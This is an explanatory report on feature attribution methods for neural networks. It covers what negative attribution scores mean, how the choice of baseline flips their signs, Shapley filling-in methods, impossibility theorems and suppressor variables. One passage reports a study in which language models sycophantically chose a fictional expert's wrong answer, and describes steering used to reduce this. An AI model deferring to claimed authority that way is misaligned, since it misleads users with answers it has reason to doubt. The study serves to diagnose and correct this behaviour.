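# What negative evidence in feature attribution does and does not tell us about model reasoning

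## What does a negative attribution score say?

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. They divide one input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into features (pixels, image patches, words) and give each feature an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to the output. For example, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) suggest in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a network that reads medical scans could provide a map of the regions behind its diagnosis, so that a doctor can check whether the diagnosis has a sensible basis.

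Many attribution scores are negative. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual display, which shows features that contribute positively to the output in red and features that suppress it in blue. Some methods lose this distinction because they report only the size of each score, not its sign. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) treats a negative score as evidence against the presence of whatever the classifier is looking for.

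A negative attribution score often means that the model counted a feature against its answer, but the arithmetic behind most scores does not establish this. A comma can score below zero, and so can a word whose removal would make the answer less likely. The rest of this report examines when a negative score justifies that interpretation.

### The output, the baseline and the sum

An attribution score always concerns one chosen output. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, and a language model computes one for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These raw scores are logits. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities, by the formula that *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) writes out for a class y:

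probability of y = exp(logit of y) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Since the probabilities must add up to one, raising another answer's logit lowers the probability of y, even if the logit of y doesn't change. A feature's score can therefore depend on whether we explain the probability or the logit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field's mathematics, uses the logit. Work on language models often uses the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus that of a named alternative.

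Saying that a feature "contributed" also requires a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame a cause for something, they implicitly imagine the cause absent. A network cannot process an input with a part missing, so a reference input called a baseline represents absence instead. It is often a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word. Choosing a different baseline can flip a score's sign.

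With the output and baseline fixed, most methods aim for contributions that sum to the change in output. In symbols, if x is the input, x′ the baseline and φᵢ the contribution of feature i:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

This property has several names, of which "completeness" is perhaps the most common.

The model f = 2a − 3b + 1 has two features, a and b. Its output is 1 at the baseline x′, where a = b = 0, and 0 at the input x, where a = b = 1. Moving a from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the output, and moving b from 0 to 1 subtracts 3, so the contributions are +2 and −3. They sum to −1, which equals f(x) − f(x′) = 0 − 1. The constant 1 is not attributed to either feature because it is the same at the input and the baseline.

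Here the minus sign on b has a clear meaning. Whatever the value of a, removing b raises the output by 3, and increasing b slightly lowers it. If f is the logit of some answer, then b counted against that answer. Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they compare all agree when a model behaves linearly like this. Most of the difficulty in interpreting negative scores comes from models that behave nonlinearly.

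The sum rule by itself does not settle the signs of the scores, even in a linear model. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample that carries over to the model above. Their scores add up to the output itself rather than to a difference from a baseline. At a = 2 and b = 1, the output is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. If a method divides that 2 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two terms, 4 and 3, then a gets 8/7 and b gets 6/7. The scores sum correctly to 2, but b's score is positive even though b lowers the output. Bach and colleagues call this an unrealistic interpretation for many classification problems and prefer a rule that follows the sign of each term. Still, the example shows that a score's sign depends on how the method divides the total as well as on the model.

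### Three quantities in the same colours

A blue patch on a heatmap may stand for any of three numbers.

One is the local slope, or gradient: how fast the output moves when the feature changes by a tiny amount. A negative slope for a pixel means that dimming the pixel slightly would raise the class score, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explain. Another is the contribution relative to a baseline. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, computes it by moving in a straight line from baseline to input:

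φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average slope for feature i along the line)

The last is the effect of removal, which one gets by replacing a single feature with its baseline value and running the model again. Here it is the original output minus the new one, so a negative number means that the output rises when the feature goes. (Other authors subtract the other way round.)

The slope can be zero even when a feature has contributed to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, even though x has raised the output by 1 from its baseline. Ranking features by slope can also give a different order from ranking them by contribution. Ancona and colleagues describe a forecast of capital that equals 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times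 another. The second has a much steeper slope, so the next dollar should go there. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000.

The slope and the contribution can also differ in sign. If b = −1 in f = 2a − 3b + 1, the slope for b is still −3, but its contribution from a baseline of zero is +3, because the coefficient and the value are both negative. Mucsányi and colleagues write that for linear models the distinction between slope and removal disappears. That is true up to a factor of the input, which may be negative. Papers also use "local" and "global" in opposite ways. Ancona and colleagues call the slope a "local" attribution and the contribution a "global" one, whereas *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls a linear model's coefficient global and the coefficient times the input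 local.

The more interesting disagreements arise when features interact. Suppose a toy model scores film reviews, with higher meaning more favourable. The word "good" adds 2, but if "not" is also present, the pair together subtracts 3. So "good" scores 2, "not good" scores −1, and "not" alone scores 0, as does an empty review. For the review "not good", with the empty review as baseline, the three quantities are these:

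| Quantity | "good" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Local slope | −1 | −3 |
| Contribution (integrated gradients) | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Effect of removal | −1 | −3 |

The word "good" is red on one map and blue on the other two. Along the straight line from the empty review to the full one, both words increase together, and the slope for "good" falls steadily from +2 to −1, averaging +0.5. The Shapley value, an alternative method from game theory, averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. It also gives +0.5, because "good" adds 2 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second. The positive and negative scores are both correct, because the contribution gives "good" some credit for its effect without "not", while the removal effect measures its effect in the review as it stands.

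This matters for a common way of explaining signed scores. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) write in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* that a negative value indicates that removing the pixel raises the probability of the class. This is true by definition if the score is the effect of removal, measured on the probability. It can be false if the score is a contribution, which is the type of score they have in mind, since they build on integrated gradients. For example, if the toy model's output is instead the score for an unfavourable verdict, every sign in the table flips. "Good" then contributes −0.5 to the unfavourable verdict on "not good", yet deleting "good" lowers the score for that verdict from 1 to 0 instead of raising it.

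Negative scores can still be useful. Ancona and colleagues removed random sets of features from real inputs and checked whether the summed scores matched the change in output. The correlation was close to one for at least some set sizes, and in an experiment on handwritten digits, blanking out the pixels with negative scores raised the output. They conclude that inputs can contain negative evidence and that attribution can identify it correctly. But on Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, all the gradient-based methods predicted the sign poorly.

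Sarpong and Commey caution more generally that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these become causal effects only under assumptions that authors rarely state. "The model counted this against the answer" does seem to be a causal claim of inhibition, meaning that more of one thing lowers another, so removing the first raises the second. Of the three quantities, the effect of removal comes closest to testing this claim, because measuring it involves changing something and rerunning the model.

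### Looking inside the model

Researchers score the internal parts of a network as well as its inputs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the standard design of language models. For each token, the model maintains a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that list. Some of these additions come from attention heads, which read information at earlier tokens and write a transformed version of it at the current one. Because the residual stream is a sum of these additions, researchers can split the final logit into a part for each component, if they set aside the rescaling steps between layers.

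Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for units with clearer meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the model's internal state as a combination of many directions, only a few of them active at once. Each direction is a sparse feature, and people can often interpret it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do this kind of research, defines a feature's activation as zero or positive. An active feature may still make an answer less likely.

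Ablation experiments replace a component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input to see what changes. Steering experiments raise or lower a feature during a run, typically by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's internal state, to see what the model does next.

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*. They gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a fictional expert who vouched for a wrong answer. When a model chose the expert's answer, they replaced the five highest-scoring tokens with filler and recorded how the internal state changed. Adding the average change back during later runs cut the rate of choosing the expert's answer from 96% to 25% in the strongest case. The published formula adds this vector with a positive coefficient,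 although one would expect subtraction because the vector captures the influence of the tokens that pulled the model towards the expert's answer.

### Four things called negative evidence

The phrase "negative evidence" covers at least four situations, and a method that detects one of them may be blind to another.

The simplest kind of negative evidence is an input that is present and has a negative score, like b in the linear model or "not" in the review.

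An absent concept can matter just as much as a present one. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of telling an Irish setter from a Sussex spaniel, where it helps both to find setter features and to confirm that spaniel features are missing. By the paper's definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if the concept's presence lowers the neuron's activation. Ordinary attribution doesn't score such evidence, because it distributes scores over what the input contains. The linear model has the same problem. At a = 1 and b = 0 the output is 3, but it would have been 0 if b had been present. The absence of b makes a difference of three points, more than a contributes, yet b's score is exactly zero because b equals its baseline value.

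Internal components can also contribute negatively to an output. A negative head is an attention head whose main direct effect is to lower the logits of particular tokens. Its negative contribution describes a part of the model rather than a part of the prompt, and there may be no corresponding word in the prompt to highlight as negative.

Suppression is hardest to see when it holds a feature at zero. Hesse and colleagues describe a simple circuit in which a neuron has a positive connection from one concept and a negative connection from another. Suppose its activation is max(0, p − 2q), where p stands for setter-like fur and q for a spaniel's snout. With the fur and no snout (p = 1, q = 0), the activation is 1, partly because the snout is absent. With both present (p = q = 1), p − 2q is −1, so the activation is 0 and the neuron contributes nothing to any later logit. Its slope is also zero,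 because a slightly fainter snout would still keep it off. Only removing the snout, or fading it by more than half, reveals the suppression.

So three of the four can leave no negative score on any input, and in two of them the score to look for may be zero. The converse problem, negative scores with no obvious evidence behind them, occurs on a large scale in the sycophancy experiments. Nguyen and colleagues scored 2.44 million prompt tokens, from 25,650 responses by five models, for their contribution to the logit of the answer each model chose. About half the scores were negative, and Nguyen and colleagues describe such tokens as ones that "resist the prediction". But the largest negative scores went overwhelmingly to punctuation, formatting and words like "the" and "of". For every model, the top 25 included no words about the expert's standing, such as "Harvard" or "Professor", and no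 words from the subject of a question.

Large scores on commas could reflect a real effect, because attention heads can gather information at any position. But we would also expect an even split between positive and negative signs if most of the signs were arbitrary, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these possibilities. Before claiming that a model treated a comma as evidence against answer C, researchers should at least delete the comma to see whether C becomes more likely, then check that the result does not depend on what they put in its place.

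## Why does the sign change with the baseline?

A feature's contribution score depends on how its actual value compares with its baseline value. Changing the baseline can therefore turn a negative score positive, even though the model and the input stay the same. This is easy to see in integrated gradients, where the difference between the two values is a separate factor in the formula.

### How the formula works

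Written out in full, integrated gradients gives feature i the score

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The number α marks a position on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). At each position, ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to feature i, with the other features held fixed. The integral averages these slopes. Multiplying the average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the feature's change from baseline to input, converts it into units of output.

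In practice, software averages the slope over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, and they advise checking that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The average matters because a network's output often changes very unevenly along the line. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) plotted the output of an image classifier, Inception V4, as a photograph faded in from a baseline. The score for the correct class rose early and then went flat, so most of the total attribution came from very faint versions of the photograph. The slope at the finished photograph would have missed that early rise.

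The score is negative when exactly one of its two factors is negative, and the baseline affects both of them.

The first factor alone can flip a sign in the linear model f = 2a − 3b + 1. With a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero, b contributed −3. If the baseline is instead a = 0 and b = 2, the slope for b is still −3, but b falls from 2 to 1, so its contribution is −3 × (1 − 2) = +3. The contribution of a is still +2. The output is −5 at the new baseline and 0 at the input, and the two contributions add up to the difference of 5.

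The effect of removing b also changes sign, since replacing b with 2 lowers the output from 0 to −3. Only the local slope stays negative, because it doesn't involve a baseline.

A different attribution method would not avoid this. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* considers methods that satisfy completeness and give zero to any feature that does not affect the model's output. If a function depends on a single feature, these two conditions force that feature's score to be the function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline. For the function −3b at b = 1, the score is −3 against a baseline of 0 and +3 against a baseline of 2. The paper also shows that requiring completeness without any baseline leads to a contradiction.

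When features interact, changing one feature's baseline can also flip the sign of the second factor for another feature. In the toy film-review model, "good" contributed +0.5 to "not good" against an empty review. If the baseline is instead a review containing only the word "not", "good" still goes from absent to present, but "not" is present the whole way. The slope for "good" is then −1 all along the line, so its contribution is −1. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example with the product of two features, where changing the baseline of one feature doubles the other's score from ½ to 1. They regard both scores as valid answers to different questions.

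### Why a pixel that matches the baseline scores zero

If a pixel has the same value in the input and the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so the pixel's score is zero however steep the slope. Sturmfels and colleagues illustrate the problem with a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets a score of zero in the explanation of the model's high-risk prediction, even though a level of 0 would be fatal.

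The same thing happens in photographs. With a black baseline, the map for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. With a baseline of another colour, the map leaves out parts of that colour instead. Pixels close to the baseline colour are also affected. Choi and colleagues point out that a nearly black pixel needs a disproportionately large slope to get a noticeable score when the baseline is black, and they show maps that miss the dark hull of a boat.

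To some extent this is intended. Sturmfels and colleagues note that the baseline is supposed to represent missing information, and nobody wants a map to highlight what is missing. The trouble is that black can also be information. (Some absent concepts escape every choice of baseline, which is a separate problem.)

The sign of an image score depends on the baseline just as mechanically. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, every pixel in a photograph with no pure black or white is above a black baseline and below a white one. For a linear classifier, switching from a black to a white baseline therefore reverses the sign of every nonzero score, even though the classifier treats the photograph exactly as before.

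### Choosing a baseline for images

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives to a black image. A blurred copy of the photograph keeps its broad colours and removes the detail, so scores measure what the detail added. Smooth regions then get little credit, because blurring hardly changes them. Random noise avoids this bias against smooth regions, but some noise pixels will match the photograph by chance, so one has to average over many noise images. They also tried the image farthest from the photograph within the valid range of pixel values. This avoids matches but represents missing information poorly, because it still contains a lot of information about the original.

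The baseline can also be the average of a dataset. Sarpong and Commey note that for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, this average is a uniform grey image, which is unlike any real photograph. A method called expected gradients instead uses many real training images as baselines and averages the resulting scores.

Choi and colleagues learn a baseline for each photograph. They first adjust the model's weights by one step in the direction that most worsens its prediction for that photograph. Then they search for a small change to the photograph that makes the original model respond as the worsened model did, and use the changed photograph as the baseline. Confidence in the predicted class should rise steadily along the path from baseline to photograph. On ResNet-18, an image classifier, the correlation between position on the path and confidence was 0.97 with their baseline and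 0.69 with ordinary integrated gradients. Their baseline is less arbitrary than black, but it also affects the signs. Because it is designed to give low confidence in the predicted class, the scores will usually add up to a positive number, so positive evidence outweighs negative.

| Baseline | What a pixel's score compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | The pixel as it is, or black | Little credit for dark objects |
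| Blurred copy | With or without fine detail | Little credit for smooth regions |
| Uniform noise | The pixel as it is, or a random value | Chance matches and unnatural images |
| Dataset average | The pixel as it is, or the usual value there | The average may resemble no real image |
| Training images | This photograph, or other photographs | Needs many samples |
| Learned baseline | This photograph, or a similar one that the model finds less convincing | Differs for every model and photograph |

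*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) examined a common test of attribution methods, which replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how fast the output falls. Across more than 15 methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, which method came out best depended heavily on what replaced the pixels. By its analysis, this happens even for linear models, where setting features to zero favours methods that measure contributions, while adding noise favours methods that measure slopes.

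Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove information without producing an image very unlike the training data. None of the existing baselines they tested did both, and those that removed more information tended to produce stranger images. They propose a new baseline, an artificial image that leaves the network's second-to-last layer close to zero, which improves the trade-off.

They also fed the classifier the baseline images alone, and it confidently predicted some class for most of them. This can change the balance of positive and negative scores across a whole map. Suppose a noise image gets a logit of 5 for "jellyfish" and a photograph of a jellyfish gets 4. The scores for the photograph must then add up to −1, so negative evidence outweighs positive evidence even though the classifier recognises the photograph correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend checking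 that the baseline's score is close to zero.

### Choosing a baseline for text

Unlike a black image, which is still a valid image, the zero vectors usually used as the baseline for text do not correspond to any word. Sundararajan and colleagues defend them by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so zero is the natural limit as words become less important.

Other baselines use real tokens. A padding token fills out short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and models usually ignore it. Replacing a word with it tests roughly what happens if that position is empty. A mask token is a blank that some models learn to fill in during training. If such a model predicts "very" in the blank before "good", then masking "not" in "not good" comes close to comparing "not good" with "very good". Deleting the word is often the most natural comparison,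 but it shifts every later word to a new position and can leave the sentence ungrammatical. Deletion also cannot serve as a baseline for integrated gradients, because there is no straight line between texts of different lengths.

Any of these replacements can itself affect the output. Researchers call it missingness bias when removing features shifts the model's predictions in a consistent direction, whatever the features were. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a model correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changes the label to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible.

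Such a bias makes irrelevant patches look like negative evidence. If black patches push the model towards "healthy" regardless of what they cover, then covering an irrelevant patch raises the score for "healthy". The patch therefore gets a negative attribution for "healthy", as though it had been a sign of disease.

In 2022, Jain and colleagues introduced a measure of this bias that compares how often the model predicts each class on intact and on partly masked inputs. Sridhar and colleagues add a small linear correction to the model's logits, trained so that the prediction for a masked input matches the prediction for the intact one. The correction reduced the bias on medical images, medical exam questions and tables of patient data. For the exam questions, they used the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and replaced words with the made-up string "UNKWORDS".

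The correction takes little compute and needs only the model's outputs, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. Some of the masked patches will have contained real evidence, and the training objective rewards an unchanged answer there too. The resulting scores also describe the corrected model, which differs slightly from the one we wanted to understand.

### Shapley values and two ways of filling gaps

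Shapley values offer another way to avoid relying on a single baseline. As in the film-review example, they average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could arrive. With d features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output when it is given only the features in S, so the last bracket is the effect of adding feature i to that set. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

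A model usually can't run on only some of its features, so computing v(S) requires values for the others. SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods, generally takes these values from a dataset and averages the model's outputs. Two common methods are marginal filling-in, which draws the missing values from all cases in the data regardless of the known features, and conditional filling-in, which draws them only from cases that match the known features. Both give the same result when features are independent, but they can give a feature different signs when features are correlated.

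The linear model f = 2a − 3b + 1 shows how. Suppose that a and b both average 0 with a variance of 1, and that their correlation is 0.9, so that someone who learns that a = 1 should expect b to be about 0.9. At a = b = 1 the output is 0, compared with an average of 1. A formula from Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, then gives these scores:

| Filling-in | Score of a | Score of b |
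|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +2 | −3 |
| Conditional | −0.25 | −0.75 |

Both rows add up to −1, as they should. Under marginal filling-in, setting a to 1 adds 2 whether or not b is known. Under conditional filling-in, the effect depends on the order. If a comes first, learning that a = 1 raises the expected output by 2 but also raises the expected value of b to 0.9, which lowers the output by 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, for a net change of −0.7. If b comes first, we already expect a to be 0.9, so learning that a = 1 adds only 0.2. The average of −0.7 and 0.2 is −0.25. In this example, a's conditional score is negative whenever the correlation exceeds 0.8, even though increasing a always increases the output.

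Conditional filling-in can give a negative score to a feature that the model ignores. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a model that outputs its first feature. In the data, a second feature always equals the first, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. When both are 0, the second feature has a conditional score of −¼ and a marginal score of zero.

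Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal filling-in is correct. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To measure the effect of one input, we should therefore set it directly and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, which is what marginal filling-in does. Rozenfeld agrees, and argues that the conditional approach treats correlations in the data as causal effects.

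The main objection to marginal filling-in is that it creates impossible cases. In Rozenfeld's own example, a model that uses age and possession of a driving licence would have to evaluate children under 16 who hold licences. Its output may be meaningless because its training data contained no such cases. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, find serious problems with both the marginal and conditional approaches. They also note that some people want an unused feature to get a score if it influences the output indirectly through correlated features. For instance, someone looking for discrimination might care that a model that never uses ethnicity relies on a close substitute for it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) defends both approaches, because conditional values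 can reveal such hidden dependencies while marginal values describe the function the model computes.

Practice is still divided. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional approach standard, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent versions of TreeSHAP, a popular implementation for models built from decision trees, use the marginal approach by default.

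The marginal approach seems clearly better for supporting the claim that a model used a feature as evidence against its answer. A negative conditional score may only mean that the feature tends to occur with something else that lowers the output.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods and models, a negative score alone cannot support the prediction that increasing the feature would lower the output, though people often read negative scores this way.

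Their main theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, which includes integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness means the same as before, except that the baseline may be a distribution, in which case the scores sum to the output minus the average output over that distribution. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

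The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

A model f with one feature is enough to see why the theorem holds. Let the feature's actual value be 1 and its baseline 0, and suppose the output rises gently as the feature goes from 0.9 to 1.1, with f(1) = 0. The score must be f(1) − f(0), which equals −f(0). But the curve between 0.9 and 1.1 does not determine f(0). If f(0) = 3, the score is −3, and if f(0) = −3, the score is +3. In both cases, a small increase in the feature from its actual value raises the output. A curve that falls between 0.9 and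 1.1 could also have either score.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class behaves that way near the input while the feature has that score. A user who sees only the scores therefore can't tell whether the model's output rises or falls as the feature increases near that input.

They state the result in terms of error rates. Someone who ignores the scores and guesses "rising" 70% of the time correctly labels 70% of rising models and 30% of falling ones, for a sum of 100%. According to the theorem, no rule based on the scores can guarantee a higher sum for every model in the class.

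This result covers the worst case and might not describe the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is more widespread. One is a calculation for curves f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They find that at x = 1, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. This holds if the baseline distribution is spread widely around an average of zero. The published statement requires only that the average of xⁿ over the baseline lie between ½ and 1, which is too weak. For example, with n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.8, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time.

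The experiments are more persuasive. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per dataset, they checked whether attribution scores predicted which gave the higher average output, raising a feature or lowering it by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simple gradients and related local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

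The theorem does not apply to the slope, because the slope is not complete. For a small enough change to a feature, the slope correctly shows whether the output will rise or fall. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again. To find out whether raising a feature raises the output, one can try several higher and lower values and compare the outputs.

They also calculate how many runs it takes to discover whether a model responds to a feature at all, provided there is a known limit L on how steeply its output can change. Sample n random values within a distance δ of the original. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in that range, they put the chance of noticing at

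1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

This approaches certainty as n grows, with no false alarms. But the number of runs needed rises exponentially when several features can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, with L = 1, a 5% change in the pixels and a 1% change in the output, roughly 20,000 runs are needed to pass 90%.

### The case for a stated baseline

The sign of a contribution is still correct for the baseline used. In the linear model, b = 1 lowered the output by 3 compared with b = 0 and raised it by 3 compared with b = 2. Similarly, a bank could explain a rejected loan by using a typical successful applicant as the baseline. A negative score for income would then mean that the rejected applicant's income lowered her result compared with the successful applicant's income. Using someone poorer than her as the baseline would give a different sign because it is a different comparison.

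On this view, the impossibility theorem shows that people try to learn about small changes near the input from a score that compares the input with a baseline that may be far away. I think this defence is right, but it requires more than printing the baseline next to the map.

 The baseline also has to be one that the reader cares about, and the model's output there has to mean something.

The eye-scan model that Sundararajan and colleagues studied shows how easily the first condition fails. Against a black baseline, the edges of retinal lesions got positive scores for the predicted disease grade, and the interiors got negative scores. The negative scores mean that changing the interiors from black to their actual colour lowered the output, on average along the path. A doctor would probably want to compare the lesion with healthy tissue, and that comparison could give a different sign.

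If only one feature differs from the baseline, its score is exactly the change in output. If several differ and interact, their scores still add up to the change, but how it is divided among them depends on the method. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first feature, while the Shapley value gives ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective. In the film review, whether "good" gets +0.5 or some other number depends on the same kind of choice, so even with a stated baseline, the sign depends partly on the rule used to divide the change.

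A user who wants to know about small changes can also choose a baseline close to the input. The theorem does not cover this case, because it requires part of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. If b is 1 and its baseline is 0.9, with everything else unchanged, b scores −0.3, which correctly indicates that a small increase in b lowers the output. With a baseline of 1.1, b scores +0.3 because the output rises as b falls from 1.1 to 1, which is the same downward slope. Computing such scores for several nearby baselines amounts to running the model repeatedly with slightly different values of b.

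## Can a feature score below zero without being evidence against the answer?

Yes, this can happen even with a sensible baseline. A feature can raise an answer's logit and still lower its probability, because it raises another answer's logit more. A feature can also score below zero when the model uses it only to remove noise from another feature. And when two features cancel each other, the one that lowers the output may score zero, or even above zero.

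### When a rival gains more

Suppose a classifier gives logits of 2, 1 and 0 to classes A, B and C, and a new feature adds 1 to A's logit, 3 to B's and nothing to C's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without the feature | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit with the feature | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability without the feature | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Probability with the feature | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.01 |

The feature's score for A is +1 if we explain the logit and about −0.40 if we explain the probability. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* calls such a feature a weak positive contributor. If ξ(y) is the amount that the feature adds to the logit of class y, the definition is

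1 < exp(ξ(y)) < average of exp(ξ(k)) over the other classes k

The left inequality means that the feature raises the logit of y. The average on the right weights each rival by the probability that the model would assign to it without the feature if y were impossible. In the example, B has a weight of 0.73 and C a weight of 0.27, so the average is about 15, much more than exp(1) ≈ 2.7.

The paper proves that a weak positive contributor always lowers the probability of y. The reason can be seen from the odds of y, which are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. Adding the feature multiplies the numerator by exp(ξ(y)) and the denominator by the weighted average. In the example, this multiplies the odds of A by 2.7/15, or 0.18, lowering them from about 2 to about 0.36. The proof assumes we know what the model would output if the feature were properly absent, so it doesn't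 remove the problem of choosing a baseline.

The weights depend on how much support the rival answers get from other features, so the same feature can have a different sign in a different input. If B's logit starts at −5 instead of 1, the same additions raise A's probability from 0.88 to 0.95. A feature can also score above zero while lowering A's logit. With B's logit starting at 1 again, a feature that subtracts 1 from A's logit and 3 from B's raises A's probability from 0.67 to 0.71.

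This may help explain why parts of an object sometimes score below zero for the object's own class. In one of the paper's handwritten-digit examples, the negative pixels inside a 9 form a 4, and those inside a 7 form a 1. Such strokes fit both digits in each pair, and the paper argues that they also distort some retraining tests of attribution methods.

Explaining the logit avoids the influence of rival classes, but a positive logit score does not by itself show that the feature favoured the answer. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a feature that adds 5 to every logit scores +5 for every class without changing any probability.

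A contrastive explanation deals with this by asking why the model chose A rather than B. It explains the logit difference, which has an exact meaning in terms of probabilities:

logit of A − logit of B = ln(probability of A / probability of B)

In the example, the feature moves this difference from 1 to −1, so it scores −2 and counts against A compared with B. The difference between A and C goes from 2 to 3, so the same feature counts in favour of A compared with C. A constant added to every logit cancels out. The contrastive score takes little compute with integrated gradients, because it is the feature's score for A's logit minus its score for B's.

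With only two classes, the probability of A depends only on the logit difference, so the feature's effects on that probability and on the logit difference always have the same sign. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and comparing A with just one of them may miss the token that gained most. To compare A with all the alternatives at once, one can explain A's log odds instead, which fall by 1.7 in the example.

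### When the feature only removes noise

Suppose we want to predict y from two measurements, x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, where d is noise unrelated to y. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses this example to introduce suppressor variables. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers y exactly because subtracting x₂ cancels the noise in x₁, even though x₂ on its own is useless for predicting y.

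*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen in medicine. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker for it differs between them. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees a large score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

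With a baseline of zero, the two measurements contribute x₁ and −x₂. In each of these cases, y is 1 and the model correctly outputs 1:

| Noise d | x₁ | x₂ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | +2 |

The score of x₂ is negative whenever the noise is positive, whatever y is. In the last row, the only measurement that contains y scores below zero, while the measurement of pure noise gets all the positive attribution.

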